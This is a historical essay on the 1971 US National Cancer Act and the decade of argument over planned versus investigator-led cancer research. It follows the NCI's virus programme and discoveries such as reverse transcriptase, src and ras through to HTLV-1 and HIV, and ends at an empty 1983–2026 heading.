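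The annual budget grew from $5 million in fiscal 1956 to $43.7 million in fiscal 1962, faster than the staff could use it well. Kenneth Endicott, the centre's first chief, asked for a pause at the end of 1957, but within months Congress had raised the budget by almost half. One veteran of the work told Rettig that the programme had produced a lot of first looks and little follow-up. In 1965 a government review, the Wooldridge Committee, complained that a substantial fraction of the contract research was of lower scientific quality. Even so, the search had helped produce drugs that worked against leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood-forming and lymph tissues. It had done far less for the much more common solid tumours, such as those of the lung and bowel.

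### Several drugs at once

Childhood leukaemia was the advocates' best evidence. A single drug could clear the visible disease, but some leukaemia cells survived and multiplied. In the early 1960s Emil Frei and Emil Freireich at the NCI began giving children four drugs together.

A simplified calculation shows why combining drugs might help. Suppose a child has a trillion (10¹²) leukaemia cells, and one in a million resists drug A. Treatment with A alone leaves a million cells alive. If one cell in a million also resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one cell in 10¹² resists both, so the pair leaves about one cell. A third such drug would probably leave none. Real drugs do worse, because cells that resist one often resist another and some cells sit where the drugs barely reach. But doctors could use this reasoning without knowing what had caused the leukaemia.

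Before chemotherapy, half the children with the disease died within four months. By the early 1970s, Rettig reports, median survival in many clinics was three years, and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of disease. Drug combinations were also producing high remission rates in advanced Hodgkin's disease, a lymphoma. Robert Mayer, then a young doctor at the NCI, recalls in KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021) that planes brought in children every Sunday night because only a handful of hospitals could treat them aggressively. Some of his colleagues elsewhere thought the NCI doctors "a little crazy" for giving people cell poisons.

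Leukaemia was an easier target for drugs than most cancers, though an optimist could see it as the first of many to yield to them. Leukaemia cells divide quickly and circulate in the blood, where drugs can reach them. Most cancers are slow-growing solid tumours, and by 1971 fifteen years of screening had found little that worked on them.

### Viruses and the hope of a vaccine

Peyton Rous showed in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens. Few people followed this up, and an expert committee advising the new NCI in 1938 left viruses out. Carl Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, dates the change to 1953, when other laboratories confirmed Ludwik Gross's work on leukaemia in mice. Gross had ground up leukaemic tissue, removed the cells and injected what was left into healthy mice, which developed leukaemia, so something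 much smaller than a cell had to be responsible. Over the next few years other researchers found more leukaemia viruses in mice, and Sarah Stewart and Bernice Eddy found a mouse virus that caused 23 types of tumour in hamsters.

If viruses caused human cancers too, doctors might be able to prevent them with a vaccine, as they were doing with polio. In 1958 the Nobel laureate Wendell Stanley and the NCI's director made this case to Congress, which added $1 million for the work. According to Baker, the aim was to find out whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them.

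In 1964 Congress provided $10 million for the Special Virus Leukemia Program. Baker, who joined the NCI in 1949 and later became its director, had spent several years reading about management and running evening discussion groups on it. He wanted to plan the search for a virus the way engineers plan a large construction job.

### The convergence technique

Baker devised the method with Louis Carrese, an industrial sociologist he had recruited. They adapted the network charts that managers used to schedule and cost large production projects, and called their version the convergence technique. As Rettig summarises it, the planners stated the goal in detail, compared ways of reaching it, chose the most promising, and divided the work into interdependent parts. They then chose the most important projects and charted them with the people, materials, buildings and money each would need.

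The chart put the work in phases, with decision points at which managers would judge whether the results justified going on. An ordinary production chart also has completion dates, but Baker and Carrese could not set tight ones because the research was too uncertain. They could say what had to come before what. For a leukaemia vaccine the order is roughly this:

1. Search tissue from patients for a virus. Does a plausible candidate keep turning up?
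2. Grow the candidate in the laboratory. Is it really a human virus, or has something contaminated the sample?
3. Show that it causes leukaemia. Researchers cannot ethically infect people to find out, so they have to rely on animals, on antibodies in patients' blood and on patterns of who falls ill.
4. Make a vaccine and test it in animals.
5. Test it in people.

Contracts fitted this scheme better than grants because the NCI could order whatever the next phase needed. Baker lists virus preparations, antibodies, special animals, laboratories that could contain dangerous material, and banks of human tissue and blood serum. Few of these were on sale in the quantity or quality required, and many existing cell cultures were contaminated or mislabelled. Better supplies would help virologists even if the programme never produced a vaccine.

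Baker, Carrese and the virologist Frank Rauscher worked out the plan for leukaemia in three weeks. The NCI approved it on 6 October 1964, and its advisory council endorsed it "enthusiastically" eight days later.

The whole sequence depended on the existence of a human leukaemia virus. The planners also had to assume that it resembled the animal viruses closely enough for the same methods to detect it, and that people could be vaccinated before they were infected. The last assumption was doubtful because some mouse leukaemia viruses pass from mother to offspring. In 1969 Robert Huebner and George Todaro of the NCI also proposed that animals, including humans, inherit tumour virus genes in every cell, in which case an ordinary vaccine would come too late.

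Good management could not produce a vaccine if the cancer virus did not exist. With a 50% chance that it existed and an 80% chance of success at each of four later steps, the chance of getting a vaccine would be 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. Perfect management of the later steps would raise that only to 50%. It was also unclear when to give up. A failed search might mean that there was no virus or that the tests weren't good enough to find it, and the second possibility was always a reason to fund another year.

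Viruses caused leukaemia in chickens, mice and rats, so it was reasonable to investigate whether they did so in people. But a chart that ran all the way to a vaccine could make that open scientific question look like a scheduled task. By fiscal 1971 the NCI was spending $31.2 million a year on virus contracts. It had also expanded the programme to cover solid tumours and renamed it the Special Virus Cancer Program.

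Many outside scientists disliked the arrangement because they had almost no say in it. Endicott, by then director of the NCI, had abolished the outside panels that reviewed contracts, arguing that their members often judged proposals from which they might benefit. His staff now made the decisions. A government committee supported him in 1966.

### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker was a wealthy New York philanthropist who had been angry about cancer since childhood, when she saw the family's laundress ill in bed with it. Her husband Albert, an advertising executive, died of cancer in 1952. She and allies including Farber spent two decades persuading friendly committee chairmen in Congress to increase the medical research budget. By 1969 the two most useful chairmen were gone and the budget was no longer growing quickly.

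Lasker found a new approach in *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal* (1968), by the physician Solomon Garb. He wanted the government to make a cure a national goal, as it had done with space flight, and thought the space programme had benefited from being run by an independent agency. Lasker gave copies of the book to her friends and helped form a Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which had Garb as co-chairman and shared an address with her foundation.

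On 9 December 1969, less than five months after the first Moon landing, the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. The advertisement, which also ran in the New York Times, was headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." In it, the committee reminded the president that 318,000 Americans had died of cancer the year before, and suggested trying to conquer the disease by the country's 200th birthday, in 1976. It quoted Farber as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." He believed the country lacked only the will, the money and the sort of planning that had put a man on the Moon.

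In the summer of 1970 the House and Senate unanimously passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976. Rettig points out that nobody in Congress, the NCI or the American Cancer Society called this goal preposterous, and that the scientific community was silent too.

### The Panel of Consultants

Lasker had meanwhile persuaded Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas to set up an outside panel to advise the Senate. The Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer had 26 members, half doctors or scientists and half lay people. Lasker helped choose them, and included enough old allies to be fairly sure of the result. She also wanted Republican businessmen whom the Nixon administration would find hard to ignore. One of them, the New York investor Benno Schmidt, became chairman.

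The Panel's staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission's programme to develop a new type of nuclear reactor. He thought medical research lacked organisation and discipline, and gave Baker a copy of the ten-volume reactor plan. Some scientists on the Panel were alarmed when *Science* reported Sweek's views, and got Schmidt to remove phrases such as "centralized control" from the draft.

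The main question was whether cancer research should leave the NIH, the NCI's parent agency. In an informal count in September 1970, only five Panel members were in favour. Schmidt and Lasker lobbied the others, and within three weeks the Panel had accepted the idea. The Panel never consulted the NIH's leaders.

The Panel reported on 4 December 1970 and made three recommendations:

- **A new agency.** A National Cancer Authority, independent of the NIH, should take over the NCI.
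- **A national plan.** The new agency should have a comprehensive plan for the conquest of cancer.
- **More money.** Spending should rise from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million the next year, and to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976.

The Panel was vague about who should choose the research. "We fudged the issue," one member admitted to Rettig. The Panel wanted central administration, but also generous grants for independent scientists wherever knowledge was not yet mature enough for a coordinated programme, and its proposal included enough money for both sides.

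The Panel's scientists finished their supporting report about two months after the Panel had agreed on its main recommendations. Joseph Burchenal, who edited the report, said "we mashed it together". The scientists listed 103 promising areas, including 23 in immunology and 16 in the study of viruses, whereas the atomic bomb's planners had been choosing among four methods. The 103 areas gave the Panel good reasons to spend more on research but not much of a plan for reaching a cure.

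### Nixon and the Senate

Nixon's budget officials had been planning another lean year for medical research. But Schmidt and other prominent Republicans were lobbying the White House, and Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was about to sponsor the Panel's bill. The historian Robin Scheffler told KFF Health News that Nixon took up the cause to deny a rival the issue, not because he especially wanted to do something about cancer. In his State of the Union speech on 22 January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and compared the effort against cancer to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon.

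Four weeks later, Nixon took much of it back in a message to Congress on health. He explained that the space programme had been a technological challenge that needed no new theory, whereas in most medical research "scientific breakthroughs are still required and they often cannot be forced". His science adviser, Edward David, had already told the medical colleges that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. The best-known objection to the Moon comparison was therefore official policy ten months before Nixon signed the Act.

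The administration opposed the separate agency, which Kennedy and the Republican Jacob Javits proposed in a bill called S. 34. In April the advice columnist Ann Landers, a friend of Lasker's, asked her readers to write to their senators in support of the bill, and about a million letters arrived. In May Nixon announced his own plan, which Senator Peter Dominick introduced as S. 1828. The two sides settled on a new cancer agency that would formally be part of the NIH but whose head would report directly to the president. The Senate passed this compromise on 7 July by 79 votes to 1.

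### The case against and the case for

Schmidt later said, in remarks quoted by Memorial Sloan Kettering, that critics thought his campaign was taking money from other fields. They also thought the campaigners would waste it on applied research because they lacked the fundamental knowledge to make that research productive.

The critics had good grounds for the second complaint. John Cooper, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told a Senate subcommittee on 9 March 1971 that cancer research lacked "the kind of scientific understanding and formulations" behind the atomic bomb and the space programme. At the same hearing, a senator asked whether ten years of effort with Apollo's budget would have conquered cancer. Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, said absolutely not, because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". He meant that nobody in 1961 could have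 known which areas would look promising in 1971. The critics saw no reason to think that planners in 1971 could predict any better.

They also argued that nobody could tell in advance which research would prove useful against cancer. A medical committee advising the government in 1945 had noted that discoveries often come from remote and unexpected fields, and concluded that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive". If the crucial finding might come from someone studying bacteria or normal cell growth, moving cancer research out of the NIH would separate it from the people most likely to help. Other institutes would then want to leave too. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, expected a large expansion of "well-intentioned mediocrity".

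Both sides drew examples from virus research. *Political Viruses* (Scheffler, 2013) compares two findings announced in 1970. One was reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that certain tumour viruses use to copy their genes from RNA into DNA. Opponents of central direction cited it as an example of what scientists find when left alone. The other was ESP-1, a particle that looked like a human cancer virus. Leon Dmochowski, one of its discoverers, campaigned for the Act. The discovery of reverse transcriptase later won a Nobel Prize and ESP-1 turned out to be a laboratory artefact, but senators could not have known this in 1971.

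The advocates' strongest argument was that patients could not wait for a complete theory and that doctors had not needed one to treat leukaemia. Farber had complained as early as 1952 that laboratory work was far ahead of its use in patients, because there were too few teams and hospitals to test promising drugs. More money could fix that shortage. The advocates also denied wanting to rely on a single approach. Kennedy said that a separate agency would still pursue many lines of research, and the Panel wanted new money for cancer without cuts elsewhere.

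They also suspected the scientists of self-interest. Kennedy pointed out that $540 million of the $770 million that medical schools received from the federal government in 1969 was for research. Huebner (1969), who ran the NCI's viral carcinogenesis branch, made the charge more bluntly in a letter. He wrote that academic scientists disapproved of large targeted programmes partly because these might fail and partly because success would leave universities' modest efforts lost in the mass of data. Huebner was not neutral either, since his own branch stood to gain from targeted money. But the NIH did try to keep its institutes growing at similar rates, and anyone who thought cancer deserved more than an even share had reason to object.

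The two sides disagreed less about money than their language suggests. Cooper's association "wholeheartedly" endorsed an attack on cancer on the scale the Panel proposed, provided it stayed within the NIH. The lack of a theory was a good argument against the 1976 deadline and detailed plans for a cure, but a weak one against more research, since a field without a theory has an obvious use for research money. Lasker never accepted that the campaign had overreached. She later told an interviewer for Columbia University that "our efforts have been too small, not too big".

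### The remark about Newton

The origin of the best-known objection, Sol Spiegelman's remark about Newton's laws, is unclear. The commonly quoted wording appears in a history written decades later, which places it among the arguments over the House bill in 1971 but gives no date or occasion. Spiegelman may have said it to a committee or a reporter, or the wording may have changed in the retelling. Whatever Spiegelman said, Cooper had made the same point to the Senate in March.

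### What researchers knew in 1971

The comparison with Newton was fairer for some parts of cancer research than for others. The table draws mainly on Rettig, including his account of the Panel's scientific report.

| Subject | Known by 1971 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outside causes | Smoking is the main cause of lung cancer, and sunlight of skin cancer. Some industrial chemicals also cause cancer. | How any of these makes a normal cell malignant |
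| Viruses | Viruses cause leukaemia and solid tumours in several animals. | Whether any virus causes cancer in people |
| Genes | Some tumour viruses can copy their genes into DNA. | Which human genes matter, and what goes wrong with them |
| The cancer cell | It multiplies without control, invades and spreads. | Any constant chemical difference from a normal cell |
| Hormones | Prostate cancers and some breast cancers need sex hormones to grow. | Why these cancers usually return after hormone treatment |
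| Drugs | Combinations give long remissions in childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease. | Why most solid tumours respond poorly |
| Immunity | The body can react against a tumour. | Whether a stronger reaction would destroy the tumour or protect it |

The right-hand column has most of what a planner would need to design a treatment. Researchers did not know what kind of fault they were looking for. The virus programme was also limited in scope. The Panel's scientists noted that it concentrated on leukaemias and sarcomas, while carcinomas, which arise in the linings of organs and glands, made up almost 90% of human cancers.

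The first row differs from the others because the science for its goal was ready in 1971. Nobody needed to know how smoke damages a cell to see that fewer cigarettes would mean fewer deaths from lung cancer. The Panel's scientists did recommend that people stop smoking, but the advertisement had promised a cure, and most of the year's argument was about laboratories and who should run them.

### The House and the compromise

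The bill met much more resistance in the House of Representatives, where Lasker had fewer allies. Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat who chaired the health subcommittee, began four weeks of hearings on 15 September and let scientists who opposed a separate agency make their case more fully than the Senate had. His own bill provided the money but kept the NCI inside the NIH. The House passed it on 15 November by 350 votes to 5. Negotiators from the two chambers settled the differences in early December, mostly on Rogers's terms, and Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, Public Law 92-218, on 23 December 1971.

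Its main provisions were these:

- **Money.** Congress authorised $400 million for fiscal 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974. An authorisation is a ceiling, and Congress votes the actual money separately each year.
- **Budget.** The NCI's director would send a budget request directly to the president. The head of the NIH and the health secretary could comment on it but not change it.
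- **The President's Cancer Panel.** Three people appointed by the president would watch over the programme and report any delays directly to him.
- **Centres.** The NCI could set up 15 new centres for clinical research, training and the demonstration of new treatments.
- **Cancer control.** The NCI would again run programmes to bring proven methods into ordinary medical practice, with $90 million over three years for this purpose alone.

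The last item came from the House. Its committee, in a report quoted in the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, was "very disturbed" to find that identifiable funding for such work had stopped after fiscal 1970. The control money brings the total to $1.59 billion, which explains why some accounts give $1.5 billion and others $1.6 billion.

Lasker complained that the House had gutted the Senate bill. She had lost the independent agency, although the direct budget and the three-member panel gave the NCI some of the freedom she wanted for it. Congress set no date for a cure and did not decide how to divide the new money between planned contracts and scientists' own proposals. That decision fell largely to the NCI's director, who at the end of 1971 was Carl Baker.

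## The cancer programme and its critics, 1972–1982

Nixon picked Benno Schmidt, who had led the Senate's panel in 1970, to watch over the cancer programme as chairman of the President's Cancer Panel. In the Panel's report to the president in January 1973, thirteen months after Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, Schmidt wrote that nobody should think of the programme as "comparable to a moon shot or an atom bomb program". Those had been crash programmes to apply known science, whereas this one combined basic research with an effort to bring patients the best treatment already available. He added that cancer was many diseases, and that a single vaccine or cure was unlikely to end them all.

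Schmidt was conceding the main point critics had made in 1971. He also told Nixon that the programme's advisers were divided. Some believed that existing knowledge, properly applied, could raise the cure rate from about a third of patients to 50 to 60%, and they wanted more money for treatment. Most of the scientists thought even the best treatment was often poor, and wanted more money for research.

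To prepare the NCI's plan, 250 scientists and doctors met in 41 sessions between October 1971 and March 1972 to list every area worth covering. A review committee under the physician Lewis Thomas warned that central planning suited some research very well and other research much less. In the annual report of the President's Cancer Panel (1976), Schmidt guessed that most scientists would have preferred no plan, and suggested that the plan's main value might be the conversations people had while writing it. James Watson had recently called the National Cancer Program a "sham" in a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Schmidt, Watson had meant only the plan, and had made this somewhat clearer in his letter of apology.

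### Where the money went

The NCI's budget rose from $181 million in fiscal 1970 to $589 million in fiscal 1974 and $998 million in fiscal 1980, but inflation offset most of the later growth. In 1971 dollars, according to the National Cancer Institute's *1980 Fact Book* (1980), the budget rose from $227 million in 1971 to about $540 million in 1975 and then hardly changed for the rest of the decade.

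The National Cancer Institute's *Fact Book* (1974) divides the money for outside research by type of award. Its figures for 1974 are estimates.

| Fiscal year | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | $120 million (50%) | $158 million (54%) | $218 million (55%) |
| Contracts | $110 million (45%) | $126 million (43%) | $169 million (42%) |
| Agreements with other agencies | $12 million (5%) | $10 million (3%) | $12 million (3%) |

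The NCI's spending on contracts grew, but its spending on grants grew faster. If training and construction are included, contracts fell from 40% of the institute's outside spending in 1971 to 28% in 1980. Nearly half of the contract money in 1974 paid for supplies and services, such as virus stocks and large-scale testing. Scientists objected when the NCI used contracts to look for new knowledge, but few minded it buying supplies and services this way.

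A little over half of the contract money went to universities and non-profit institutes and about a third to companies, according to the President's Cancer Panel (1974). The largest contractor in fiscal 1973 was Litton Bionetics, which had 21 contracts worth $16.5 million. It ran the NCI's new research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the army had worked on biological weapons.

Schmidt reported that about half of the NCI's outside spending in fiscal 1972 went to basic research. For 1976 he put basic research at 52% of the whole budget, or $396 million, up from less than $100 million in 1970. These totals depend on what counts as basic. The 1976 figure includes $79 million of research contracts in fields such as virology, which many critics regarded as the worst example of targeted research. Schmidt could call this work basic because it was meant to explain how viruses and cells behave.

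### The Zinder report

The Virus Cancer Program, the NCI's planned search for human cancer viruses, drew the heaviest criticism. Applicants for NIH grants had to satisfy a study section, a panel of mostly outside scientists who scored each proposal. Many of them believed that the virus programme's contracts were reviewed less strictly. Complaints also came from inside the NCI. Around the start of 1973, the National Cancer Advisory Board, which the Act had created to advise the institute, asked nine scientists under the geneticist Norton Zinder to examine the programme. Zinder insisted that this was "a review, not an investigation". The group met contractors, NCI staff and the working groups that reviewed contracts.

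*Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, published in The Cancer Letter in March 1974, reported the committee's severe findings. Most members of the working groups held generous contracts, and new members tended to acquire them. Until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own contracts. NCI staff were in the "embarrassing if not illegal" position of writing contracts for outsiders to support the staff's own research. Renewal was almost automatic, which the committee thought partly explained the poor quality of some of the work. The programme's targets had become fuzzy since 1964 while its budget kept growing, and it now seemed to be "an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence".

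The money was also concentrated. According to the NCI, the programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts in fiscal 1973, although The Cancer Letter gives the year as 1972. The NCI's other virus research consisted of about 100 grants worth $7 million in total. The average contract was therefore worth about $320,000 and the average grant about $70,000.

Zinder's committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, and said that most scientists agreed. It did not want the NCI to spend less on viruses. Its scientific objection was to the programme's timing, because it believed the managers had assumed that virologists already knew enough to control virus-caused cancer fairly soon.

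They recommended that the NCI should:

- end every existing contract within three years and let anyone compete for the money
- rebuild the working groups with a majority from outside the NCI, drawn at first mostly from scientists who were not in the programme
- give those groups the power to refuse proposals and help direct the research
- offer the programme's viruses, cells and chemicals to any scientist on merit, since well-qualified outsiders could not always get them
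- keep the central supply service, the testing programmes and the close contact between laboratories.

The advisory board adopted these recommendations and appointed four of its members, led by Harold Amos of Harvard, to see that the NCI carried them out.

The staff replied in June 1974, in a document that the Cancer History Project reproduces in part. They denied that they had ever thought the problem would be easy. The 1964 plan partly supports each side, since it extended to a human vaccine but set no tight dates. The staff also argued that the law required them to use contracts, because Congress had told the NCI to find out whether viruses caused human cancer, and only a contract allowed it to specify the work. The 131 contracts supported 2,290 people, who had produced 1,183 publications in one year. These figures show that the money reached many scientists, but they don't measure the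 quality of the work, which was the critics' complaint.

The staff addressed conflicts of interest by saying that 14 reviewers rated each project by secret ballot. A secret ballot is not much protection if the voters hold contracts from the same fund. The NCI seems to have partly accepted this, because it next announced a new review committee of 60 scientists, with more than half of those at any meeting to come from outside the NIH.

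### The argument on television

In early summer 1974, NBC broadcast *The War Within the War on Cancer*. The Cancer Letter's *National TV Attack on Cancer Program Gets Response from Schmidt* quotes two Nobel laureates from the transcript. Arthur Kornberg of Stanford said that the government had diverted money from basic research and the training of young scientists to pay for the war on cancer. Salvador Luria of MIT called the whole approach a misunderstanding of the nature of research. Sol Spiegelman, a former member of the advisory board, said that cancer research could not flourish "in the midst of a biological desert".

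Schmidt answered in a speech to biochemists about a week later. The NCI's research grants had tripled from $72 million in 1970 to $217.7 million in 1974, and it was spending more on grants than its entire budget had been in any year before 1971. But he admitted that other NIH institutes had suffered cuts, and said this worried him deeply.

Both sides were largely right, because they were talking about different budgets. The NIH's total budget rose from $1.14 billion in 1970 to about $2.5 billion in 1977, and the NCI's share of it doubled from 16% to about a third. Funding for the rest of the NIH rose from roughly $960 million to $1.7 billion. After adjustment for the inflation in research costs that the NCI reported, that was an increase of little more than a tenth in seven years. Some institutes did worse than the average, and a biochemist whose work had no connection with cancer could easily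 have been worse off.

It is harder to say whether the cancer programme caused the cuts. The Panel did not believe so, but Schmidt conceded that it was "difficult to prove the contrary". Nixon's budget office was also cutting training grants at the time, including the NCI's, over Schmidt's objections.

Some members of the advisory board thought Schmidt's totals missed the point. Amos said someone with "a pure idea" was now less likely to get a good review or funding than before 1971. Philippe Shubik said the cancer programme had changed the atmosphere. Schmidt replied that these scientists might not be impressed by the NCI's money for basic research, but they would soon react if it were cut.

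### Reverse transcriptase, 1970

Biologists were meanwhile finding out what kind of fault makes a cell cancerous. The first of the three main steps came before the Act.

To use a gene, a cell copies its DNA into RNA, a similar molecule, and follows the RNA to build a protein. In the 1960s most biologists assumed that genetic information never went from RNA back to DNA. This made Peyton Rous's chicken virus hard to explain. Its genes are made of RNA, yet infected cells stayed cancerous as they kept dividing, as if their own DNA had changed. In 1964 Howard Temin of the University of Wisconsin proposed that the virus made a DNA copy of its genes, which then became part of the cell's DNA, but few people believed him.

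In 1970 Temin and Satoshi Mizutani, and separately David Baltimore at MIT, looked inside virus particles for an enzyme that could copy the virus's RNA into DNA. They opened the particles and added the building blocks of DNA, one of them radioactive. The radioactive blocks joined into long chains. An enzyme that cuts up DNA destroyed the chains, which showed that they were DNA. When the researchers destroyed the virus's RNA beforehand, far less DNA formed, so the RNA must have been the template. The copying enzyme became known as reverse transcriptase, and viruses that use it this way as retroviruses.

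The discovery explained how a virus could change a cell permanently. It also gave laboratories a way to make DNA copies of RNA and a chemical test to detect retroviruses nobody had yet seen.

Temin had a grant from the NCI, and Baltimore had grants from the NIH and the American Cancer Society. Neither was carrying out a step in the virus programme's plan, though Baltimore's mouse leukaemia virus came from the programme's supplies.

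### A cancer gene in healthy birds, 1976

If Huebner and Todaro were right that animals inherit tumour virus genes, a healthy chicken should have the gene that Rous's virus uses to cause cancer. Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop at the University of California, San Francisco, tested this with Peter Vogt of the University of Southern California.

1. Vogt had isolated mutant viruses that could still multiply but no longer caused tumours. They had lost a stretch of RNA containing one gene, called *src*.
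2. Stehelin used reverse transcriptase to make short, radioactive DNA copies of the normal virus's RNA.
3. He mixed these pieces with RNA from a mutant. Matching strands stick together, so every piece that had a counterpart in the mutant paired up. The pieces left over came from *src*.
4. He mixed the leftover pieces with DNA from healthy chickens, and they stuck to it.
5. The team repeated the test with quail, turkey, duck and emu. The pieces stuck to the DNA of all four, but less tightly the more distantly the bird was related to a chicken.

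The differences between the birds' copies of *src* followed their family tree, so a common ancestor must have had the gene tens of millions of years ago. If a virus had recently carried it into all these birds, the copies should have been almost identical. The simplest explanation was that the virus had picked up *src* from a chicken. Bishop and Varmus's laboratory later found the gene in mammals too.

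Huebner and Todaro were right that healthy cells contain a gene like the virus's cancer gene, but wrong about its origin. The cell's gene was a normal one that could cause cancer when altered or overactive, so other causes of cancer, such as chemicals, might work by damaging genes like it.

Bishop and Varmus had grants from the NIH and the American Cancer Society, but their papers from these years, like Vogt's, also credit a contract from the Virus Cancer Program. Grants and contracts, the two forms of funding in dispute, therefore both helped pay for the decisive experiment.

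### One changed letter in a human tumour, 1982

The bird experiment did not show that such genes cause cancer in people, because most human tumours contain no virus like Rous's. Robert Weinberg's laboratory at MIT, among others, started with human tumours instead. The researchers put DNA from a human bladder cancer into mouse cells growing in a dish, and a few of the cells started to grow like cancer cells. They then extracted the DNA of those cells and used it to transform a fresh batch, which removed most of the irrelevant human DNA and kept the gene responsible.

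In 1982 three groups isolated the gene, led by Weinberg, Michael Wigler at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York state, and Mariano Barbacid at the NCI. It was a human version of *ras*, a gene that virologists already knew from viruses that cause tumours in rodents. Researchers swapped pieces between the tumour's copy and the normal human one, tested each hybrid in mouse cells, and narrowed the difference down to a single letter of DNA. The change replaced the twelfth amino acid in the protein that the gene encodes. Later work showed that the normal protein passes on a signal to grow and then switches itself off, while the altered one tends to stay on.

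A single mutation did not fully explain cancer. It could make the mouse cells cancerous only because they were already partway there. But in 1971 nobody could say which human genes mattered or what went wrong with them, and now researchers had identified one such gene and the exact change in it.

The NCI helped fund the work of all three groups. Weinberg worked at MIT's Center for Cancer Research, which Luria had founded with NCI money soon after the Act. Watson ran the laboratory where Wigler worked, which received $3.9 million from the NCI in fiscal 1980, almost all of it in grants. Luria and Watson, two of the programme's best-known critics, were running institutions that it supported and that did the kind of research they had accused it of neglecting.

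### No vaccine

On the simplest reading, the Virus Cancer Program failed. It ended in 1978 without producing a vaccine or finding the human leukaemia virus it had set out to find. Scheffler told MIT News that it "didn't find the human cancer virus". No single such virus turned out to exist, although viruses cause about one cancer in six.

An essay on the history site Bunk adds that work on vaccines took time away from studying the environmental, behavioural and social causes of cancer. The budgets partly support this. In 1974 the NCI planned to spend about $60 million on the Virus Cancer Program and $36 million on its carcinogenesis programme, which studied how chemicals and other agents cause cancer. By 1980, however, it was spending more on chemical and physical causes ($124 million) than on biological ones ($106 million).

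Smoking was the largest known cause of cancer, and a shortage of research money was not the obstacle to reducing it. In November 1973 the advisory board passed a resolution on cigarettes and lung cancer and sent it to the White House, which lost or ignored it. The board passed another in June 1974, asking for laws to reduce the danger.

### From leukaemia viruses to HIV

In 1980, two years after the programme ended, Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI described HTLV-1, the first known human retrovirus, which causes a rare leukaemia. His group had learned to keep human T cells, a type of white blood cell, growing in a dish, and detected the virus in them with the reverse transcriptase test.

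Gallo recalls in *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research* that the *Journal of Virology* immediately rejected the first major paper on HTLV-1. The editor's view was more or less that everyone knew human retroviruses did not exist. Gallo gives several reasons for this attitude. One is that a leading New York laboratory had repeatedly claimed to detect such viruses in many cancers, and nobody could substantiate the claims. These failures during the eager search of the 1970s made a real discovery harder to believe.

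In 1983, less than two years after doctors first described AIDS, Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris isolated the virus now called HIV. They grew cells from a patient's swollen lymph node and found reverse transcriptase in the fluid around them. The next year Gallo's laboratory published much stronger evidence that the virus caused AIDS, and grew enough of it to make a blood test.

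Baker quotes the NCI geneticist Stephen O'Brien, who said the virus programme's money "did empower us" to recognise the cause of AIDS as a virus and to see how it worked. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, also traced knowledge of AIDS to earlier research on viral genes and cancer. Baker and O'Brien both worked at the NCI, and a French team was the first to isolate the virus. But the methods came from cancer virology, and Barré-Sinoussi, a member of the French team, had studied mouse leukaemia viruses at the NIH in the 1970s. If AIDS had appeared in 1965, nobody would have had the enzyme test or a reliable way to grow the cells.

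### How much credit the plan deserves

Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the planned programme itself led to the oncogene theory. Historians have usually described the theory as a radical break from the idea that viruses cause cancer. The NCI's administrators wanted a vaccine, but virologists lacked the materials and methods to look for one, so the administrators paid a network of laboratories to develop them. The resulting experiments undermined the programme's original assumption and pointed to the cell's own genes.

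Life Sciences, a Florida company with $1.4 million in NCI contracts in fiscal 1973, became a major supplier of reverse transcriptase to laboratories. Huebner, who had helped lead the programme, proposed the hypothesis that the San Francisco group tested. Researchers could change direction when a search failed. According to *Steve Oroszlan*, a colleague's memoir of the virologist, Huebner supported a survey of cancer patients for one family of viruses. When the results were negative, the group moved on to retroviruses.

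By January 1976, two months before the *src* paper appeared, the programme's director, John Moloney, was praising its basic research. In The Cancer Letter's *High Quality of Basic Research Impressed Moloney at VCP Meeting* (1976), he described scientists "using the virus as a handle" to study how cells become cancerous. That was a sensible strategy even if viruses caused few human cancers, because a gene that causes cancer was much easier to find in a tumour virus such as Rous's, which has four genes, than in a human cell, which has about 20,000.

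Watson also changed his mind about the virus programme. In 1982 he told the NCI's director that the programme's reputation as a failure was an "unfair public misconception", because most if not all viral oncogenes probably had human counterparts.

The claim that planning led directly to the theory is less convincing. Temin had proposed his DNA-copy hypothesis in the same year the NCI drew up its plan, and he and Baltimore found reverse transcriptase on ordinary grants. The later experiments drew on so many sources of money that nobody can show what would have happened without the contracts. Open competition might have produced the same discoveries sooner or for less, especially since Zinder's committee found that good scientists outside the programme could not always get its materials.

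On balance, the programme was a poor way to get a vaccine, but it helped scientists learn what cancer is, though probably wastefully. Its most valuable parts were the shared supplies and the freedom of good laboratories to follow a surprising result. Two years before anyone found *src* in a healthy chicken, Zinder's committee had wanted to keep the supplies and open the rest of the money to competition.

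## What happened to cancer deaths and treatments, 1983–2026

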